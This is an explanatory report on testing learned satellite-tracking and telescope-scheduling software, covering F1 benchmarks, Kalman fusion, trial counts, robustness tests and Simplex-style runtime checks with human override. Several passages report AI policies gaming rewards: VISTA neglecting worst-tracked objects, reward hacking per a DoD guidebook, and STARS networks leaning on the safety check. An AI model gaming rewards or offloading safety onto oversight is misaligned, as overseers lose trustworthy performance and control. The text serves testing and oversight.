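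The developers compared this approach with four other learned methods under the same training budget. They trained each method with ten random seeds, which change details such as the network's initial values. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of real events found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | What the developers trained for this task | Mean F1 | Standard deviation over 10 seeds |
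|---|---|---|---|
| GURU's frozen encoder | A small network on top | 0.628 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, a language model | The whole model | 0.622 | 0.029 |
| PatchTST, a time-series model | The whole model, from scratch | 0.621 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model | The whole model | 0.603 | 0.021 |
| Chronos-2, a frozen time-series model | A small network on top | 0.577 | 0.004 |

GURU had the highest mean score, but its lead over the next two methods was within the variation between seeds, as the developers acknowledge. If its precision and recall were equal, a model with that score would miss about 37 of every 100 real events, and about 37 of every 100 warnings would be false. That may be good enough to help decide what to check first, but it is far too weak to decide whether a satellite should move.

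The developers emphasise GURU's consistency across seeds, but the comparison is uneven. GURU and Chronos-2 kept their large networks frozen and trained only a small one, so less could vary between seeds. The developers also report that their method for pretraining GURU's best encoder often led to collapse, in which the embeddings lose the differences between objects. An alternative method was more stable. The small spread is therefore weak evidence of whether a newly pretrained encoder would perform as well.

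All five methods compared were learned, so the scores do not show whether GURU finds dangerous approaches better than a standard physics calculation. The labels came from official reporting criteria rather than actual collisions, so a high score would mean good agreement with those criteria, including any errors in them.

The rest of the satellite system is at several stages of development. It has to screen about 500 million possible pairs from roughly 34,420 objects.

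| Part of the system | Status reported by Grosvenor and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Learned scoring of close approaches | Measured, with the F1 scores above |
| Classifying types of manoeuvre | Measured, with scores of 0.95 to 1.00 after training entirely on simulated data |
| Flagging unusual objects and discarding pairs that can never meet | Running |
| Propagating the remaining objects over seven days | Running |
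| Calculating the closest approach, miss distance and probability of collision | In refinement |
| Combining all the evidence into one ranked list of alerts | Designed |
| A gate for unfamiliar inputs on every component, with a fallback | Designed, with prototypes in several applications |

The calculation of closest approach and collision probability would confirm a learned risk score, but it is still being refined. The paper nevertheless describes its requirement for a validated reference as "measured" for space. The developers have built and used physics software, but the F1 scores come from the learned model alone, so they don't measure how often the physics would correct the model or how many dangerous approaches the complete system would miss.

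The centre also could not apply the d² test directly to GURU's forecaster, because the forecaster produces an embedding, not a position in kilometres. It would have to check a later output, such as a manoeuvre alert, against a new measurement. The developers' separate physics calculation of miss distances does not show whether the embedding was right. A dangerous pair that the learned ranking placed too low might never receive a detailed check.

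### Fusing the model with the reference

A different approach is to combine the learned model and the reference into one estimate, so that neither one judges the other. Narayanan, Gul Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *State Forecasting in an Estimation Framework with Surrogate Sensor Modeling*, do this for periods when no sensor can see the satellite. Their learned model forecasts what the sensor would have measured. In its simplest form, it predicts each measurement z as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

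z(k) = α₁ z(k−1) + α₂ z(k−2) + … + α_l z(k−l)

A simple orbital model, which ignores drag and other disturbances, predicts the satellite's state. An extended Kalman filter then combines this prediction with the learned model's forecast, treating the forecast as though it were a real measurement. The learned model supplies patterns that the orbital model leaves out, and the orbital model lets the filter estimate full position and velocity from partial measurements.

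In simulations of the International Space Station's orbit, the fused estimate worked well when the true motion included the effect of the Earth's bulge. With noisy measurements of distance and direction, it matched a filter that received real measurements throughout. That test assumed the sensor could always see the station. The method also worked for a simulated orbit near the Moon.

It did worse when the station's motion included drag, because the learned model did not capture the gradual loss of energy. On the elongated orbit of a Molniya satellite, the error was about 100 times that of the filter with real measurements. Narayanan and colleagues also tried a mathematical oscillator, giving the reference model the wrong damping value. Both the fused estimate and the filter with real measurements failed, so fusion cannot be relied on to repair a bad reference.

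Fusion can also hide a disagreement that a comparison would reveal. Suppose the learned model and the propagator predict positions 4 kilometres apart along one coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. The d² test gives 8, above the one-coordinate limit of 6.63, and flags the case. A Kalman filter instead places the satellite halfway between the two predictions and reports a smaller standard deviation of 0.7 kilometres. The learned model may be right if the satellite fired its thruster, and the propagator may be right if it didn't, but the fused position is 2 kilometres from both predictions.

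The filter's error estimate can shrink even when nobody has observed the satellite, because the filter treats the learned forecast as new evidence. That forecast comes from old measurements, which also helped to set the filter's starting state. In two of the noisy simulations, the researchers tuned the filter by trial and error, and its estimates then stayed within their expected error bounds. At the tracking centre, an error estimate that was too small would push A down the telescope's ranking, just as the mix-up with B did.

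The centre could still use fusion to keep custody of A through a cloudy night. Its software should run the d² test before combining the predictions and keep them separate if they disagree. It should also record how much of the fused estimate came from forecasts rather than observations. When the sky clears, the officer can point the telescope using the fused position, then check that position against the new measurement.

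## Test reliability and robustness

A validated reference can reveal errors in individual predictions, but the tracking centre also needs to know how often the whole system fails. Testers therefore run the complete system many times under known conditions and count the failures. They should set the conditions, measures and pass marks before the first run.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on testing AI-enabled systems during development. Unlike the department's operational test manual, it does not bind programmes. But it covers reinforcement learning, which the manual leaves out, so it offers some official help with testing a scheduler like VISTA. Its section on reinforcement learning is short, and the department plans a fuller one in a later edition.

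### What the official guides ask for

The guidebook divides the work into four steps. Testers first check whether the data cover the intended operating conditions, whether anyone could have poisoned them, and whether the split between training and test data is defensible. They then test the model by itself, including how much small changes in input alter its output. Next they test the complete system containing the model. They keep tracking the system's performance after it is fielded.

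A traditional test plan measures performance at selected points and assumes that it changes smoothly between them. This works for aircraft because their behaviour mostly changes smoothly and physics predicts the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that a learned model can fail at points scattered throughout its operating range, with no theory to predict where. A tracker that correctly separates two satellites at 0.5 degrees apart and at 2 degrees might still confuse them at 1 degree. Testers therefore need one set of tests to measure average performance and another to search for the worst cases.

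The guidebook summarises test frameworks that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) produced in 2024. The office recommends the same model-testing process for every type of machine learning: write a test plan, select and clean the data, train and test the model, and document each stage. A programme should ask the office for the current versions before relying on those from 2024.

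Metamorphic testing, one method on the CDAO's list, is useful when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, if the tester makes every measurement of satellite A less precise, the software should not report a more certain track.

The guidebook is less helpful on scoring reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense treats the reward used in training as the natural measure of performance, reasoning that any better measure would also make a better reward. But VISTA's developers found that rewarding low average uncertainty led the policy to neglect the worst-tracked objects, and a tester using the same average could have missed the problem. The guidebook also makes testers responsible for detecting reward hacking, in which a policy earns rewards without doing the intended job, and they need a measure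 other than the reward to detect it.

### Define the conditions and a failure

The centre's specification covers clear nights, satellites above a certain brightness, and tracks no more than two days old. Testers need a number for each condition and a definition of one trial. A trial could be the complete system following one satellite through one night. The system fails if its predicted position is ever off by more than 5 kilometres, if it attaches the track to another satellite, or if it loses custody without first warning the duty officer.

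The centre's users, as well as its engineers, should make these choices. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers earn a bonus for detecting every attack. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. A supplier whose bonus depended only on how few satellites its software lost track of might build software that opens a new track for every faint speck of light.

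### Choose measures for tracking

No single score covers everything that the centre needs from a track.

| Measure | What testers record | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | Distance between the track and the satellite's true position | Satellites that have no track at all |
| Missed tracks | Time during which an observable satellite has no track | Tracks that exist but are badly wrong |
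| False tracks | Tracks that match no real satellite | Real satellites that the software ignores |
| Identity swaps | Times that a track moves from one satellite to another | Satellites merged into one track |
| Custody | Share of the time that the centre could find the satellite again and confirm its identity | A priority satellite lost within a good average |
| Calibration | How often the true position lies inside the stated error region | Error regions too large to be useful |

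Even position error takes more than one number to describe. If nine out of ten predictions are off by 1 kilometre and the other is off by 30, the median error is 1 kilometre, the mean is 3.9 and the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 9.5. The Department of Defense notes that extreme errors are not unusual in learned models, so testers should report the worst error alongside the average.

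A calibration test compares the stated uncertainty with the actual error. If the software draws a region that should contain A's true position 90 per cent of the time, about 90 positions should fall inside it in 100 independent trials. A count from 84 to 96 could easily be due to chance, but a count of 70 would show that the software was overconfident. Testers need to know the true positions accurately, either from a simulator or from satellites whose operators share precise navigation data.

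A tracking system can become overconfident if it treats repeated errors as independent. Gurung and Sathananthan (2026), in *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals*, found this in a simulated system that tracks three drones from the echoes of mobile-phone signals. Their filter lowered its stated altitude error with every new measurement, although part of the error was the same each time and could not average out. The stated error was 5 to 16 metres, while the expected error from a single measurement was 13 to 23 metres. When they kept the stated error from falling below the single-measurement value, the spread of one drone's altitude errors also fell, from 18.5 metres to 7.3.

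A tracker can be well calibrated overall and still be worse than a classical method at identifying which tracks to trust. *Constrained Diffusion for Data-Scarce Orbital Monte Carlo in Constellation Tasking* (Ramadan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned tracker on simulated satellites with two plausible orbits each. The tracker's 90 per cent regions contained the true path in 92 per cent of ordinary test cases, which is close to ideal. Each method then accepted the half of its tracks that it rated most certain. Counting tracks that ended more than 100 kilometres off as false, the learned tracker had a false-acceptance rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the best classical method.

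### How a good score can hide a failure

Tracking software can improve its identity scores by merging separate objects into one track. Gurung and Sathananthan recognised that their tracker might do this, because it discouraged new tracks near existing ones. It scored 0.43 on IDF1, an F1 score for identities that rewards both reporting correct identities and finding all the true ones.

Suppose a different tracker followed one drone perfectly and ignored the other two. Everything it reported would be correct, but it would find only a third of the true identities, giving an IDF1 of 0.5. It would also have no identity swaps or false tracks, so on those measures it would look better than a tracker that tried to follow all three.

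To guard against this, the researchers counted tracks at moments when the three drones were far enough apart, in distance or speed, for the radar to separate them. A count close to one would have been a failure, but the system produced three tracks in every run. They also tested it with no drones present and found almost no false tracks. The tracking centre could run both checks, using nights when A, B and C are clearly apart and recorded images of empty sky.

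The scoring rule can also hide failures. Gurung and Sathananthan reported an average horizontal error of 9.2 metres, counting only estimates within 20 metres of a drone. When they removed that limit, the error rose to 35.5 metres. The limit also made the newer tracker appear more accurate than a simpler version that assumed a fixed altitude. When all estimates were counted, the simpler version had the lower average error, though the difference could have been due to chance. The newer tracker had attempted more of the difficult cases, and the limit had excluded its worst results.

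Improving one measure can also worsen another. A change to the rule for starting new tracks raised coverage, the share of time that a drone had an estimate within the 20-metre limit, from 41.5 to 57.9 per cent, but it also raised identity swaps from 3 to 11 per run. The researchers left the change switched off because the command system receiving the tracks needs stable identities. A centre that only wanted to know whether anything was in the sky might reasonably switch it on.

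### Build the test population

The test population, meaning the satellites, orbits and nights on which testers run the system, should resemble the centre's future work. Testers can divide the catalogue by orbit, brightness and manoeuvre history, draw satellites at random from each group, then draw nights for each satellite. They should keep every night of a test satellite out of training, because a model trained on one night's data from a satellite can score better on that satellite's other nights than it would on a satellite new to it.

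The Department of Defense says that test data can be too similar to the training data or too different from it. If the two sets are too similar, testers learn little about how the model performs in conditions that were not in the training data. The model may fail if they are too different, and testers then learn little about why. Measures of similarity are still a research topic, so experts largely have to judge how different the test data should be.

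Random sampling can also miss rare cases that matter. If B crosses A's patch of sky on one night in 50, there is a 30 per cent chance that 59 random nights include no crossing. Testers should add crossings deliberately and report those results separately, because mixing them into the main score would make crossings look more common than they are.

Simulation can supply cases that the centre has not recorded, but the choice of simulated orbits can change the result. Ramadan and colleagues studied this with 800 reference trajectories from the orbit simulator Basilisk. They drew 512 for training, 96 for validation and 96 for testing from the same range of orbits. The remaining 96 came from a shifted range of generally higher, more elongated and more steeply inclined orbits.

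They then trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, to generate starting conditions for new orbits, and Basilisk calculated the paths. On ordinary orbits, the largest version's output resembled the test set about as closely as the output of two simple methods, making slightly altered copies of known orbits and fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. The diffusion model's orbits were much less like individual training examples than the altered copies were, so it added variety without losing realism.

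None of the six generators could imitate the shifted orbits. A classifier trained to distinguish generated trajectories from real shifted ones scored 0.991 to 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Using eight times as much training data from ordinary orbits reduced the largest diffusion model's mismatch by about 80 per cent on ordinary orbits, but by only 6 per cent on shifted ones.

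A second experiment shows why testers should examine whole paths. A related diffusion model had to fill in the path between a fixed start and end. The researchers compared the result with a Lambert solution, the path that simple two-body gravity gives between two positions in a set time. The diffusion paths differed from it by 29.2 kilometres on average, while Basilisk's own trajectories differed by 5.7. Some of Basilisk's difference is expected, because it included forces that the Lambert solution ignores. The diffusion path was closer to the Lambert solution than Basilisk's in only 5 of the 800 cases. Its endpoints matched exactly, so a tester who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

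Ramadan and colleagues ran 4,000 simulated campaigns with the same tasking software and 16 observing satellites, 1,000 for each of four test populations. They used matching random seeds so that only the population differed.

| Test population | Average custody |
|---|---|
| Known orbits, repeated | 47.0% |
| Known orbits, slightly altered | 46.1% |
| Mixture of bell-shaped distributions | 51.8% |
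| Diffusion model | 46.3% |

Custody was about 5.5 percentage points higher with the mixture than with the diffusion model (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 8.1 points). The researchers could not distinguish results for the other two populations from the diffusion model's. If a contract required 50 per cent custody, the same software would pass when tested with the mixture and fail with the other three. The mixture may simply have produced easier orbits, so its higher score doesn't show that it is a better generator.

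These experiments used only simulated data, without manoeuvres, missed detections or constant measurement errors, so their custody figures are little evidence of how a system would perform in real operations. The experiments are good evidence, though, that a custody score means little unless the tester also describes the population. The tracking centre should agree the population with the supplier before testing, and repeat the test with a second plausible population. The system has not clearly passed if the two results differ by more than its passing margin.

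### Run the tests

Testers should freeze the software version and run the complete chain, from the telescope image to the officer's screen. For simulations, the Department of Defense recommends running the actual software on its intended operating system and processors, because tests on a substitute could miss important failures. Live tests then check whether the simulation matches reality at selected points.

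The test equipment can also distort the result. In the drone study, the simulation ran about 17 times slower than the events it represented. The tracker deleted any published track that had received no update for 5 seconds of real time, so tracks expired before the next simulated detection arrived. Coverage was 14.6 per cent and could not have exceeded 38 per cent. When Gurung and Sathananthan replayed the same detections at the radar's intended pace, coverage was 41.5 per cent. At the slow pace the tracker seemed mainly to miss drones, but at the intended pace false tracks were also a large part of the error. If the tracking centre replays recorded nights at ten times normal speed, it should check that every timer in the software follows the recorded time.

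After measuring average performance, testers should search for failures. They might start with B passing 1 degree from A, then vary the separation, B's brightness and the age of A's track, moving each time towards the settings that gave the largest error. This search can find failures at settings that fall between those in an ordinary test plan. Testers should keep these runs out of the reliability count because they chose the conditions to make the system fail. For small neural networks, formal methods can sometimes prove a limit on the worst error. The Department of Defense cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. That is far smaller than a large language model but may be large enough for a learned filter.

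### How many trials are enough

If a system passes each independent trial with probability R, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is Rⁿ. For a system that is exactly 95 per cent reliable,

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A system that is 95 per cent reliable would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 59 trials, and a less reliable one would have an even smaller chance. Testers who see no failures in 59 trials can therefore claim at least 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. With 58 trials, the chance of passing them all is still just above 5 per cent. The same method gives the other numbers in the table, with an extra term for the ways in which one failure could occur.

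| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testers have to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose they plan 59 trials, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 93. A system that is only 95 per cent reliable now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing to about 7.5 per cent. The confidence falls to 92.5 per cent, although the final tally looks the same as in a test planned for 93 trials.

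A plan that allows no failures will also often reject good systems. A system that is 99 per cent reliable would pass the 59-trial plan only 55 per cent of the time, but the 93-trial plan 76 per cent of the time. The supplier may therefore prefer to pay for the longer test. The centre should also consider whether 95 per cent reliability is enough. If the centre follows 12 satellites a night, a system that only just meets that standard will fail at least one trial on about 46 per cent of nights.

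All of this depends on the trials being independent. Suppose testers simulate satellite A's orbit 59 times, changing only the random noise in the measurements, and every run succeeds. If success depends mainly on the shape of the orbit, they have effectively run one trial, which supports a reliability of only 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If they spread the 59 runs over six distinct orbits, the result would support about 61 per cent. Noise also affects the outcome, so the effective number of trials is usually somewhere between the number of orbits and 59, but testers can't assume it is 59. Ramadan and colleagues make the same point about their own work, where repeated random seeds made the estimates more precise without adding any new objects.

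In the drone study, the newer tracker seemed to keep identities better than the simpler version after five runs. After ten, that advantage had disappeared, and Gurung and Sathananthan withdrew the claim. All ten runs used the same flight paths, and adding more random noise to those paths would not have revealed what happened when the researchers turned one drone onto a diagonal path. Identity swaps rose from 3.0 to 8.6 per run. The researchers had predicted that IDF1 would fall, but it barely changed, and the radar became worse at giving each drone its own detection instead.

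The centre should therefore count satellites rather than runs. If it tests each satellite on several nights, it can define a trial as all of those nights together and record a failure if the system fails on any of them. A report might read: "We drew 93 satellites at random from near-circular orbits and followed each for three clear nights. The system failed on one satellite. With 95 per cent confidence, it is at least 95 per cent reliable over three nights." The report should also name the software version, because a retrained model needs new evidence.

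### Test robustness against a stated limit

Robustness tests move the system outside its specified conditions. Some engineers call a model robust if its output changes little when its input changes, and others if its worst results are still acceptable. The Department of Defense prefers a definition based on the mission, in which a robust system performs acceptably under all the conditions it could meet. NSPM-11 does not define acceptable performance, so the programme has to set a limit for each test. The limits below are illustrative.

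| Test | What testers do | Limit of acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor loss | Close the telescope for two nights | The software keeps custody of every priority satellite, or warns staff before the error region outgrows the telescope's field of view |
| Degraded data | Double the measurement error and remove a third of the detections | The median position error no more than doubles, and the 90 per cent region still contains the true position at least 85 per cent of the time |
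| New manoeuvre | Have A fire its thruster in a way absent from the training data | The software flags a change within two observations and loses A in no more than 5 per cent of runs |
| Deception | Insert false detections, at times and places that a red team chooses | No single false detection leads to a collision alert without a second observation |
| Distribution shift | Use orbits outside the training range | The error is no more than 10 per cent above the classical filter's, or the classical filter takes over |

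During a sensor loss, the tracker has no new measurements, so its error inevitably grows. The test checks whether the stated error grows as fast as the actual one. If the stated error grows too slowly, the duty officer will trust the estimate too much and point the reopened telescope at the wrong patch of sky.

Testers should degrade the data in steps, because a learned model's performance can drop suddenly. A system that still works with 50 per cent more measurement error may lose half its tracks with 60 per cent more. The duty officer needs to know where that drop begins, and a single test at double the error would not show this.

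The size and timing of the thruster firing matter in the manoeuvre test. After a small firing just before dawn, the satellite drifts from its predicted path all day before the telescope can observe it again. Testers should include firings too small to detect the next night, as well as large ones that put A closer to B's predicted position than to its own.

Showing that the system resists deception requires a different kind of evidence, because an adversary does not choose attacks at random. If a red team fails 59 times, that shows only that this team, with its time and knowledge, did not find a way in, not that the system resists 95 per cent of attacks. The limit in the table therefore concerns the consequence of a false detection. A false point of light 3 kilometres from A's predicted position can pass the centre's association test, so the software will sometimes accept one. The second observation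 keeps that mistake from reaching the commander as a collision alert.

Distribution shift can affect calibration as well as accuracy, even in classical methods. In the tests by Ramadan and colleagues with two plausible orbits, the 90 per cent regions of two classical methods contained the true path about 94 and 93 per cent of the time on ordinary orbits, but only 87 and 85 per cent on shifted ones. The learned tracker did better on the shifted orbits, at 91 per cent. In a separate test with few observations, another learned tracker kept its coverage near 97 per cent on shifted orbits, but its error regions grew from about 148 kilometres to 266. The larger regions correctly reflected the greater uncertainty, but a region that large may be no use for pointing a telescope. Testers should therefore set a maximum size for the region as well as a minimum for how often it contains the true path.

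If the software switches automatically to a classical filter when inputs are unfamiliar, testers have to test the switch too. The Department of Defense recommends verifying that the monitor detects unreliable output in real time, that the switch happens soon enough, and that the fallback performs adequately in the cases it takes over. Testers can easily overlook the fallback, which may have an excellent record on ordinary satellites and still fail on the unusual orbits that trigger the switch. Testing whether the duty officer can make the same switch by hand requires separate trials with people.

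Showing 95 per cent reliability for each of the four tests other than deception would take at least 236 independent trials with no failures. For the less dangerous ones, the centre could accept 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, which takes 22 trials each. It should use some of the trials this saves to test combinations of conditions. An adversary who wants A to disappear would fire its thruster while clouds cover the telescope. Software that passes the sensor-loss and manoeuvre tests separately may still fail when both happen on the same night.

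## Build and test the means to overrule and stop the system

Software can pass every reliability test and still ignore a commander's new priority, or turn the telescope after an officer has rejected the command. NSPM-11 requires AI to be steerable and controllable, so the tracking centre has to build controls that testers can measure.

Testers assess steerability by comparing the rankings before and after an instruction is changed, and controllability by timing the officer's response. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that controllability also requires a check that can block an action, since asking a model to be careful does not stop it.

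### The Simplex pattern

Long before learned models, engineers had a similar problem with software that performed well but was too complicated to verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) questioned the common belief that building software in diverse ways makes it robust, and proposed using simple software to control complex software. Simplex, the design that GURU extends, applies this idea by letting the unverified component act only while the verified one can still take over.

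A University of Illinois lecture explains the idea with the example of a student who must write a sorting program. A fast, correct program earns an A, a slow, correct one a B, and an incorrect one an F. He can reliably write a slow method, but has only a 50 per cent chance of getting the fast one right. If his program tries the fast method, checks the result and runs the slow method when the check fails, he gets at least a B.

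A program can check a sorted list before anyone uses it, but a telescope can't undo a turn, so the check on its controller has to look ahead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a rule for calculating what could happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safe controller ran from then on. If the system could break a limit at any point, the safe controller takes over immediately.

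Suppose the telescope must stay at least 10 degrees from a bright Moon. It is heading straight for the Moon at its top speed of 3 degrees per second, and it brakes at 1 degree per second squared. It needs 3²/(2 × 1) = 4.5 degrees to stop. If the check runs every half-second, the telescope can travel another 1.5 degrees before the next check. The safe controller therefore has to take over once the telescope is less than 16 degrees from the Moon.

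Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. They also describe a rescue in May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A human override would not have helped, because the only person at the controls was unconscious.

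Losing custody of a satellite takes longer, but the centre can also switch to the classical scheduler too late. Suppose the position uncertainty for each of three priority satellites will outgrow the telescope's field of view in two hours, and the scheduler needs a 30-minute slot for each satellite. It has to take over within 30 minutes to keep custody of all three, even if the sky stays clear.

Simplex spares engineers from verifying the check again whenever the supplier retrains the model. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that its guarantees fail if the real machine differs significantly from the engineers' model of it. If worn brakes slow the telescope at half the expected rate, it needs 9 degrees to stop, so the 16-degree limit is too small.

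The original design also protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the model and the check share a computer, one crash can disable both. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the safe controller and the switching logic on separate hardware to protect them from malware in the complex controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant learned components can share faults. A second copy of the ranking model would therefore be a poor fallback.

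### Checking one telescope command

Suppose the duty officer approves an observation of C for 21:00. Just before the telescope moves, a runtime check applies these tests in order. The limits are illustrative.

| Test | The command passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every value has a unit and the command has not expired | Block |
| Pointing limits | C is at least 15 degrees above the horizon and the telescope can reach it in time | Block |
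| Exclusion zones | The whole turn avoids the Moon and any area that the commander has closed | Block |
| Valid track | C's track is less than two days old, its error region fits the field of view and nobody has disputed its identity | Refer to an analyst |
| Human approval | A named officer approved this satellite, time and track | Refer to the duty officer |

The format test matters because software that read an angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as 0.5 degrees would point the telescope almost at the horizon. GURU's rules engine guards against this by working on records that include the type and unit of each value.

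If the command passes every test, the telescope turns to C. A block stops that command, and the officer can choose another satellite. A referral holds the command until a person resolves the problem. If nobody acts before the slot starts, the telescope keeps to the approved classical schedule.

The check can also withdraw the model and fall back to the classical scheduler for the rest of the shift, for example if no ranking arrives on time or if the check blocks three of the model's commands in an hour. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control automatically once the system is safe and stable. At the centre, an officer should approve the model's return, because half an hour without problems doesn't mean anyone has found the fault.

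Approval has to refer to a particular estimate of a track. If the officer approves the observation at 20:50 and a new detection moves C's track at 20:57, the estimate she approved is out of date. Requiring a new approval after every small update would wear her out, so the check could ignore changes smaller than a tenth of the field of view. If the check stops working, the telescope should reject new commands and park.

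None of these tests would catch the mix-up between A and B, because A's track would look recent, precise and undisputed.

### What STARS built and tested

The Air Force Research Laboratory combined a learned controller, a runtime check and an operator's console in a three-year programme called STARS. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes its hypothetical mission, in which one or more satellites fly around another to inspect it. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposes how to move each satellite. The runtime check passes the command or changes it to keep the satellite within its limits. An operator supervises, sets the limits and can send scripted commands that override the network.

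The programme developed checks for up to 14 constraints at once, such as keeping a safe distance, charging the battery and not pointing sensors at the Sun. A Simplex-style check discards an unsafe command and switches to a backup controller. STARS mostly used a gentler method, which finds the permitted command u closest to the one the network wanted:

minimise ‖u_wanted − u‖², subject to every limit

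If the network commands a thrust of 1 newton and the limits allow 0.6, the satellite applies 0.6. Using the closest permitted value works for thrust, but it would be a bad way to correct a telescope command. If C is inside the Moon's exclusion zone, the closest permitted direction points the telescope at a patch of sky without C, which the officer never approved. The centre's check should block that command and let her choose again.

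The team tested the network and the check in a laboratory where drones imitated satellites. The drones stayed on task and within their limits despite real-world disturbances. On two types of processor suitable for spacecraft, the networks and most versions of the check took well under 2 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for a system that acts ten times a second. In the test closest to the centre's telescope, a person with a joystick acted as the unverified controller, and the check kept a pointing device out of a cone-shaped exclusion zone.

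A model bought together with a check may depend on that check to behave safely. Networks trained with the check let it take over in risky situations, instead of behaving safely themselves, unless the reward penalised interventions. Testers at the centre should therefore count how often the check intervenes, and run the model in a simulator with the check switched off. They should also time the check on unsafe commands, because STARS found that it ran faster when the network's commands were already safe.

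The console let operators swap one trained network for another, change limits, reorder them and turn them on or off, and the system responded in real time. Hobbs and colleagues had hoped to let operators change the balance between goals, such as saving fuel and finishing quickly, during a mission. A separate study trained networks that could do this, but the method was not mature enough for the console. Operators had to pick a network already trained for roughly the balance they wanted, and then had few ways to direct its actions. They therefore steered the system mostly through the limits rather than the learned controller. A centre that bought a similar design could forbid observations of C quite easily, but might struggle to make the model give C more weight.

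The team also left studies with experienced spacecraft operators for later. STARS is good evidence that a check can restrain a learned controller in real time, but it does not show that operators understand the console well enough to use it under pressure.

### What the Pentagon's testers should examine

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises test teams on military systems that act physically and independently. It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it does not cover the centre's ranking software. It would probably cover software that turned the telescope unless an officer vetoed the command. Much of the advice is useful in either case.

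| What testers examine | Use for a system that only advises |
|---|---|
| Whether the display lets a person make an informed choice to approve or reject | Applies directly |
| Handovers between software and people, including when nobody responds | Applies to switching between the model and the classical scheduler |
| Failure paths, such as invalid inputs, lost networks and crashes | Applies directly |
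| A runtime check that can intervene | Applies where an approved recommendation becomes a telescope command |
| Whether a supervisor responds to alerts in time | Needed if the centre lets software schedule routine observations |
| Reliable operation with no person involved | Useful for matching detections to tracks, which nobody approves one by one |

The Department of Defense also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding unsafe commands before a test. The analyst asks what happens if someone fails to give a command, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too briefly. For example, withdrawing the model too early might start the classical scheduler before it has loaded that night's catalogue, and withdrawing it too briefly might let the faulty model resume after one slot.

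A case study by Bowers and Thomas, which the guidebook summarises, applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, the analysts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the software and people were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe was itself potentially unsafe. Testers should therefore treat the stop button as another part of the system that can fail.

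### A test sheet for the centre

The numbers in this test sheet are illustrative.

| Test | What testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Change a priority | Double C's priority, then restore it | C overtakes A in the next ranking, B stays third, and the old ranking returns afterwards |
| Reject a task | Reject all observations of C until morning | The telescope does not observe C before then, whatever the task is called |
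| Withdraw the model | Run the classical scheduler alone for ten nights | The centre keeps custody of every priority satellite and at least 90 per cent of those it would hold with the model |
| Cut the link | Disconnect the model, then the telescope, during a shift | The telescope follows the approved schedule or parks, and ignores expired commands after reconnection |
| Stop a turn | Press stop at full speed while the model's computer is overloaded | The telescope stops within 4 seconds |
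| Time an override | Measure from the ranking's appearance until the telescope reaches the officer's choice | Every override finishes within the 5 minutes available |

Testers should also try raising C's priority by only 20 per cent. Its score would rise from 0.92 to about 1.1, still below A's 1.27, so C should stay second. Testers can't predict a learned policy's ranking with a simple formula, but they can repeat the change across hundreds of simulated catalogues and look for cases where a higher priority lowers a satellite's rank. The model fails the test if the supplier has to retrain it before it responds to a change in priority.

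A rejected task can return by accident. The software might offer C again under a new task number, as an unidentified object or as part of a search of the same patch of sky. Testers should therefore compare where the telescope points with where C is, rather than search the log for C's name. If another satellite passes close to C, the software should request the officer's approval before observing that satellite.

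Recorded nights can't show how the classical scheduler would have performed, because the telescope recorded only what the model chose to observe. Testers need to compare the scheduler with the model in a simulator first, then on live nights. They should start the classical scheduler with the catalogue that the model leaves behind. If the model had neglected some satellites until they were almost lost, a fresh catalogue would hide the problem.

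For the timed test, suppose an officer typically takes 120 seconds to notice a problem, 90 to choose another satellite and 20 to enter the choice. The check takes 5 seconds and the telescope needs 60 to turn. The total is 295 seconds, and an officer who takes 10 seconds longer to notice the problem misses the slot. A total of typical times doesn't show such misses, so testers should time each override from start to finish and report the slowest. If the margin is too small, the centre could show rankings earlier or give the officer a single key that holds the telescope still while she decides.

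### Keeping the check switched on

Staff learn to bypass a check that blocks too many good commands. With 12 slots a night, the centre sends 4,380 commands a year. If 10 are dangerous and the check blocks all of them and 5 per cent of the good ones, only about one block in 23 is justified. Blocking only 1 per cent of the good commands would raise that to about one in five.

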